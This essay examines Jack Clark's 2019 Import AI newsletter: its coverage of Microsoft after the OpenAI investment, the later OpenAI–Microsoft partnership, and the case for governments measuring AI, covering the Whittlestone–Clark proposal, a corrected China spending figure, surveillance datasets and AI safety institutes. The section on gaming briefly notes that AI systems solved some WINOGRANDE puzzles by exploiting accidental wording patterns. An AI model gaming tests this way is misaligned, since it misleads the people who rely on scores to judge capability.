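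In November Clark wrote favorably about two Microsoft products, the code completion tool in issue 172 and the Bing search engine in issue 174. He was impressed by how quickly Microsoft had taken BERT from research to worldwide use in Bing. Engineers had cut the time for a query from 77 milliseconds to 6 by running the model on Azure's graphics chips and optimizing the code, and more than 2,000 virtual machines now handled over a million such calculations a second. Scott's email, which Clark had presumably not seen, shows how slow and difficult it had been at first to put BERT into Bing.

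Issue 174 also had an item on Gates, who had said in Beijing that countries with open research systems would pull ahead. Gates had received Scott's email five months earlier. Clark doesn't mention the investment in any of these items, and the omission is worse in the Bing item because Azure was by then OpenAI's exclusive cloud. He did disclose in issue 173 that he had once worked with the developer of a driving simulator.

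There is no good evidence that the deal changed Clark's judgment of Microsoft. In early July, before the announcement, he covered two studies that found faults in Microsoft's image recognition service, but both found similar faults at Google, and a handful of items is too few to compare. He also neglected news in which OpenAI had no stake. Issues 153 to 161 have nothing on AlphaStar's anonymous online StarCraft II matches, which DeepMind and the game's publisher announced in July, and issue 158 mentions the game only in passing.

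### The partnership since 2025

OpenAI later dropped its cap on profits. Altman explained that the cap had made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort", according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*. Investors had also put pressure on OpenAI, which had reportedly agreed in its two previous funding rounds to let them reclaim tens of billions of dollars if it did not remove the nonprofit's control by certain dates.

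Under the structure that OpenAI announced on 28 October 2025, the company became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, but holds ordinary shares instead of a claim on all returns above a cap. The foundation received about 26% of the company, and Microsoft about 27%.

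Microsoft's exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products ended in 2026, as *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported in July. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) had reported in June that new terms left Microsoft free to compete directly with OpenAI. By the end of July, Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing, had completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI for a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. In October, OpenAI brought its models to Google's cloud, which put them on all three big American platforms, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026).

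Microsoft has been trying to reduce its dependence on OpenAI and now uses in-house models for some features in its apps (Stan, 2026, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*). But an analysis of its filings suggested that around 70% of its AI revenue still came from OpenAI (Corden, 2026, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*).

OpenAI's prediction about cost has held up very well. Amazon alone has invested 50 times Microsoft's initial investment, and Fortune quoted Altman in 2024 as saying he didn't care whether OpenAI spent $500 million or $50 billion a year on the way to AGI. OpenAI was wrong to predict that it could raise such sums without turning to products, since it became one of the largest consumer technology companies in the world. The critics were right about openness, as OpenAI released no new language model weights between GPT-2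 and 2025. They were only partly right about independence. OpenAI avoided becoming a branch of Microsoft by growing large enough to bargain with several giant companies at once, though this did not make it the counterweight that people had hoped for in 2015. Overall, the evidence favors the critics' view of what the money would change, and OpenAI's view that it could not have stayed at the frontier without it.

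## Should governments measure AI themselves?

Although Microsoft had its own AI researchers, its technology chief took until 2019 to see how far the company had fallen behind Google. Governments were in a much worse position to judge. Clark thought they should learn to measure AI themselves, and he made the case in pieces, usually at the end of items on other subjects.

### The argument in the newsletter

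In the longest piece, the drone item in issue 157, Clark gave two reasons for spending public money on measuring and forecasting AI. The results would help governments direct money toward good uses and provide the data to justify spending to counter bad ones. He believed, without giving a basis for the number, that people could "get ahead of 95% of the bad stuff" if they developed decent intuitions about where AI and drones were heading.

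Two items from September show what Clark had in mind. In issue 162, he covered an Australian who had used a homemade drone to lift himself in a chair above a reservoir, and then fished from it. The aviation safety authority had never seen such a case and wasn't sure how to respond. Clark suggested that policymakers would be better prepared for cheap, powerful drones if they spent more on tracking how people use them. Two weeks later, after Houthi rebels in Yemen claimed a ten-drone attack on two Saudi oil facilities, he warned in issue 164 that without such tracking "we'll be surprised by a tragic, large-scale event". He also noted that the attackers had probably steered the drones by hand or by GPS, so the attack is a good reason to track drones but weak evidence for measuring AI.

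In issue 165 Clark covered a bill from four members of Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment. The office had written reports for Congress on advanced science and technology for about two decades, until Republicans closed it in the mid-1990s. (Clark counted two Democrats and two Republicans behind the bill, but only Senator Thom Tillis was a Republican.) Under the bill, the office would report faster, bring in experts from industry and universities on rotation, and avoid duplicating the work of Congress's other research bodies.

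Clark argued that without such an office, elected officials depend more on lobbyists for information. He himself lectured congressional staff on AI while working for an AI company. He was "confident something will happen eventually", but the bill never became law.

The federal government did keep some records. In issue 174 of Clark's newsletter, Matthew van der Merwe summarized a report that covered three years of federal AI research and matched government programs to the goals of a national plan. Readers could learn what the government had paid for, but not much about how capable AI had become or who was using it.

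### The 2021 proposal

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) turned these scattered remarks into a plan. Jess Whittlestone worked at a Cambridge University center that studies existential risk, and Clark had by then moved to Anthropic. The paper defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as doing so repeatedly. AI products need both because developers keep updating them, so a system that passes a test in the spring may fail it in the fall.

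Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to look first at systems already in use. Their model was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred face recognition systems, found that many worked considerably better for some demographic groups than for others, and published about 1,200 pages of further technical analysis. Whittlestone and Clark proposed running such tests continuously.

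Governments would also follow research through published papers, benchmark scores, dataset sizes and the computing power behind each result. One suggestion was to track scores on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, alongside scores on ImageNet-A, a set of about 7,500 unaltered photographs that researchers chose because they confuse image classifiers. When Clark covered ImageNet-A in issue 156, classifiers that got most of ImageNet right scored less than 3% on it. If the ImageNet score rises while the ImageNet-A score barely moves, systems are becoming more capable without becoming much more reliable, and a government should be careful about where it lets people use them.

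Governments could pay for tests where no good ones existed. From 2015 to 2017, Amazon ran an annual contest in which robots picked items from shelves and stowed them. The company then ended the contest, apparently because it was disappointed with the progress. A government might have continued it, since knowing that progress is slow also helps officials plan for automation.

Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should set the goals and keep the core data and tools, while universities and companies could do some of the technical work. This would give governments staff who understood AI and could advise other departments. They saw the main danger as a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government". To avoid this, they recommended starting with small pilot projects, each for a department that already wanted the results.

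Regulators could use the results to check whether products complied with the law, buyers could consult public rankings, and funding agencies could find neglected research. Because language models become more capable when trained with more computing power, officials who knew which companies were using the most could also guess where the next powerful system would come from. Without government measurement, the two predicted, companies would release harmful products that governments had no tools to address, surprised politicians would pass hasty laws, and industry would pay for measurements that served its own interests.

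The proposal excluded the period before a model's release, when a warning would have been most useful. Whittlestone and Clark said that governments should test what is commercially available and not seek more access to corporate information than an ordinary customer gets. Under that rule, no official could have examined the full GPT-2 in the months when OpenAI was deciding whether to release it. The restriction did make the plan easier for companies to accept, including Clark's new employer.

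### How much China was spending

China is a useful test of the argument because the newsletter got a basic number badly wrong. In issue 164, van der Merwe reported that the US president's 2020 budget request included $1 billion for non-military AI research. He called this modest compared with the Chinese state's spending, which he put at "tens of billions of dollars per year".

Twelve weeks later, in issue 176, van der Merwe withdrew the figure. CSET, a Georgetown center Clark had ties to, had collected the few public disclosures and estimated that the Chinese government spent $2.0–8.4 billion on AI research and development in 2018. Only a small part went to basic research. Van der Merwe admitted he had used the wrong figure twice without enough evidence, and wrote that it was "unsettling how easy it is for falsities to become part of the received wisdom".

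The new estimate was also very uncertain. The top of its range is more than four times the bottom, and van der Merwe told readers to treat it as a rough order of magnitude. Still, even the lowest reading of "tens of billions", $20 billion, is more than twice the top of CSET's range. The comparison with the United States also depends on whether defense is counted. CSET's range for China is two to eight times the $1 billion in the American request, which left out defense. It was in line with US federal plans for 2020, presumably because those plans included military research.

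An error this large could have affected policy. A government that believes its rival spends twenty times as much has a strong reason to hurry, and people in a hurry tend to see safety work as a delay. It may also spend money on the wrong thing, for example by trying to match a Chinese lead in basic research that the estimate gives little reason to believe in. The $12 billion a year that two Stanford directors requested in October would have looked like catching up under the old figure, but it was more than China's whole public AI budget under the new one. The plan might still have been worth the money, but Beijing would have had good reason to see it as an escalation.

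There is no sign that anyone in government relied on the newsletter for the number, but the claim was widespread, and van der Merwe was an unlikely person to repeat it. In August, in issue 160, he had criticized the investor Peter Thiel for treating AI mainly as a military technology and warned that an arms race could lead both countries to neglect safety. If someone that wary of race talk could pass on a false figure that encouraged it, a busy congressional office could easily have done the same.

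### What Chinese papers revealed

Clark learned about Chinese AI mainly from published research, which he often read as a sign of surveillance to come. In issue 173, he described RWF-2000, a set of 2,000 five-second surveillance clips from YouTube, half of which show violence. Researchers at Duke Kunshan University and Sun Yat-sen University used it to train a system that classified about 87% of test clips correctly. Clark expected such systems to alert guards, or eventually drones, to fights.

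The paper shows that a small team could build a violence detector from public videos. It doesn't show that anybody was using one, and the detector's accuracy suggests that nobody should have been. If one clip in a thousand from a real camera shows violence, and the system is right 87% of the time on both violent and nonviolent clips, only about one alarm in 150 would be correct. Deepfake detectors have the same problem, but it is worse here because the detector is less accurate and violence is probably rarer than deepfakes.

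WiderPerson, which Clark covered in issue 167, is harder to interpret. It contains 13,382 images with almost 400,000 labels marking pedestrians, cyclists and other people, and systems pre-trained on it did better on two other pedestrian datasets. Clark thought it illustrated how closely surveillance and AI research are related. But software that finds people in a picture does not identify them, and self-driving cars need it as much as police cameras do. The research was also only partly Chinese, since the University of Southern California worked on it with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the search company Baidu and a university in Nanjing.

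In issue 158, Clark reported that Fudan University and the company Ping An OneConnect had photographed 119 people from four angles and sorted about 200,000 images into 54 facial expressions, including boredom and disapproval. The researchers listed security among the possible uses, along with medicine and education. Clark warned that the science of reading emotions from faces was contentious. A list of possible uses in a paper's introduction is weak evidence of a plan, because researchers often include one to show that their work matters.

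UER, a toolkit from Renmin University and the internet company Tencent, let developers assemble language models from interchangeable parts and had nothing to do with surveillance. It followed the same approach as BERT and GPT-2, both about a year old or less. Someone tracking research could reasonably conclude from this that American methods reached Chinese laboratories within months, but could not tell which models Tencent ran in its products.

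The best evidence about actual use came from a leak, which revealed details that papers on pedestrian detection could not. In issue 175, Clark summarized documents obtained by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists on the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system that the Chinese state used in Xinjiang. IJOP combined data from cameras, street checkpoints and informants to list people for the authorities to investigate or detain. In one week it produced 24,412 names.

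But the documents revealed less about the technology. Clark thought that systems like IJOP "might actually work", unlike earlier attempts at computerized control in Chile and East Germany. A long list of names shows that the police could generate suspects efficiently, but not that the software could tell who was dangerous. The journalists wrote that it flagged ordinary people for seemingly innocuous reasons. Even if it was inaccurate, it could still do enormous harm to the people on the list.

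### "What about the US?"

In issue 172, Clark reported on a Reddit discussion about the number of surveillance papers from Chinese laboratories. Some machine learning researchers replied that science was not responsible for its later uses, and others called the question paranoid. Another reply was that both China and the United States do a lot of this. One participant, who worked on recognizing individual animals, pointed out that techniques developed for tracking people also help monitor endangered species.

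Several items in the newsletter support the comparison with the United States. A week later, van der Merwe described a US military database with biometric records of 7.4 million people, including allied soldiers. Between 2008 and 2017 the Pentagon put 213,000 people on its watch list, and biometric and forensic matches led to the arrest or killing of 1,700 people. In September Clark had covered San Diego's plan to install thousands of streetlights with cameras, which a local group wanted to halt until residents had discussed it. Researchers in Minnesota were working out how drones and ground robots could watch an area continuously, and the German Aerospace Center had published photographs taken from helicopters for counting crowds.

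IJOP is still alarming. People in San Diego could protest on television, and Clark was probably right that China was the largest developer and user of surveillance AI. But a program that counted only Chinese papers would make ordinary computer vision research look like a national plot and overlook American systems that Congress could regulate. The fair approach is to ask the same questions in both countries: who runs the system, how many people it covers, how often it is wrong and what happens to the people it flags.

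### Can universities and companies do the job?

Groups outside government were already measuring a lot. CSET corrected the spending figure, and Stanford's AI Index published annual statistics on the field. In issue 154, Clark covered researchers at two Australian universities who had submitted the same images to services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft over 11 months. They found that the three services gave different answers, and that a single service's answers could change without the company properly telling its customers. In 2018 an academic audit called Gender Shades had shown that commercial face analysis worked better for some genders and skin types than for others, and IBM responded by updating its system.

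This impressive record weakens any claim that only a government can measure AI. The case for government is mostly about scale and permanence. Whittlestone and Clark pointed out that projects at think tanks and companies may be short-lived and lack a government's access to national data. Gender Shades was a single audit of a few companies, whereas NIST tested more than a hundred systems. Gender Shades also built on a dataset and methods NIST had developed earlier, so public measurement had made the academic work easier.

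Company reports are a weaker substitute for government measurement. OpenAI published useful findings on GPT-2, but it also chose its research partners and decided how the results should affect the model's release.

### Gaming and national rankings

A score becomes less informative once people have a reason to raise it. Even without official pressure, AI systems had learned to solve some of the original 273 pronoun puzzles behind WINOGRANDE by exploiting accidental patterns in the wording. Tests also became outdated quickly. When a Facebook model approached the human score on SuperGLUE in August 2019, one of the test's creators, Sam Bowman, said there were still hard open questions about how to measure progress on real tasks. The problem remained in 2026, when *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, noted that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

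Governments can reduce gaming by changing the tests often, keeping some of the questions secret and checking how products perform in use. Rankings of countries are harder to defend. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to compare national strengths in AI, and suggested that monitoring might give a state "a strategic edge". Those passages invite the kind of competition van der Merwe had warned about. He replied in issue 176 that cooperation depends on countries having an accurate picture of each other. In this case the better estimate did make China look less threatening, but a different result could have had the opposite effect. False figures were already circulating, though, so a government that declined to measure would still have faced talk of a race, with less evidence to counter it.

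### Information without power

The most serious objection is that a government can know about a problem and still do nothing. The Office of Technology Assessment, for example, could only advise. Whittlestone and Clark answered that publishing results itself creates pressure, and IBM's response to Gender Shades supports this. But IBM had customers who cared about the result, and such pressure would have had little effect on the police in Xinjiang.

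Rules on AI are not much use without measurement. The European Union's 2019 AI ethics guidelines were voluntary, and nobody checked whether companies followed them. In October 2019, a German government commission proposed regulating AI according to how likely and how severe its harms were, with a full or partial ban on the riskiest uses. A regulator would need some way to assess those risks to run such a scheme.

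Governments have since built part of what Clark asked for. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in 2023, and the United States set up a counterpart within NIST. In 2024 the two institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They had more access than the 2021 proposal had asked for, but only because Anthropic agreed, and neither had the power to stop the release.

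More recent proposals would require companies to cooperate. *The Closing Window* recommends mandatory reporting of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and legal protection for employees who report problems. Otherwise, it warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. US bills in 2026 also proposed outside testing. Such laws would close the gap Whittlestone and Clark left in 2021, but a government also has to decide in advance which results would justify delaying or blocking a model. Without the power to do either, it can only publish a bad result and hope that embarrassment leads the company to act.
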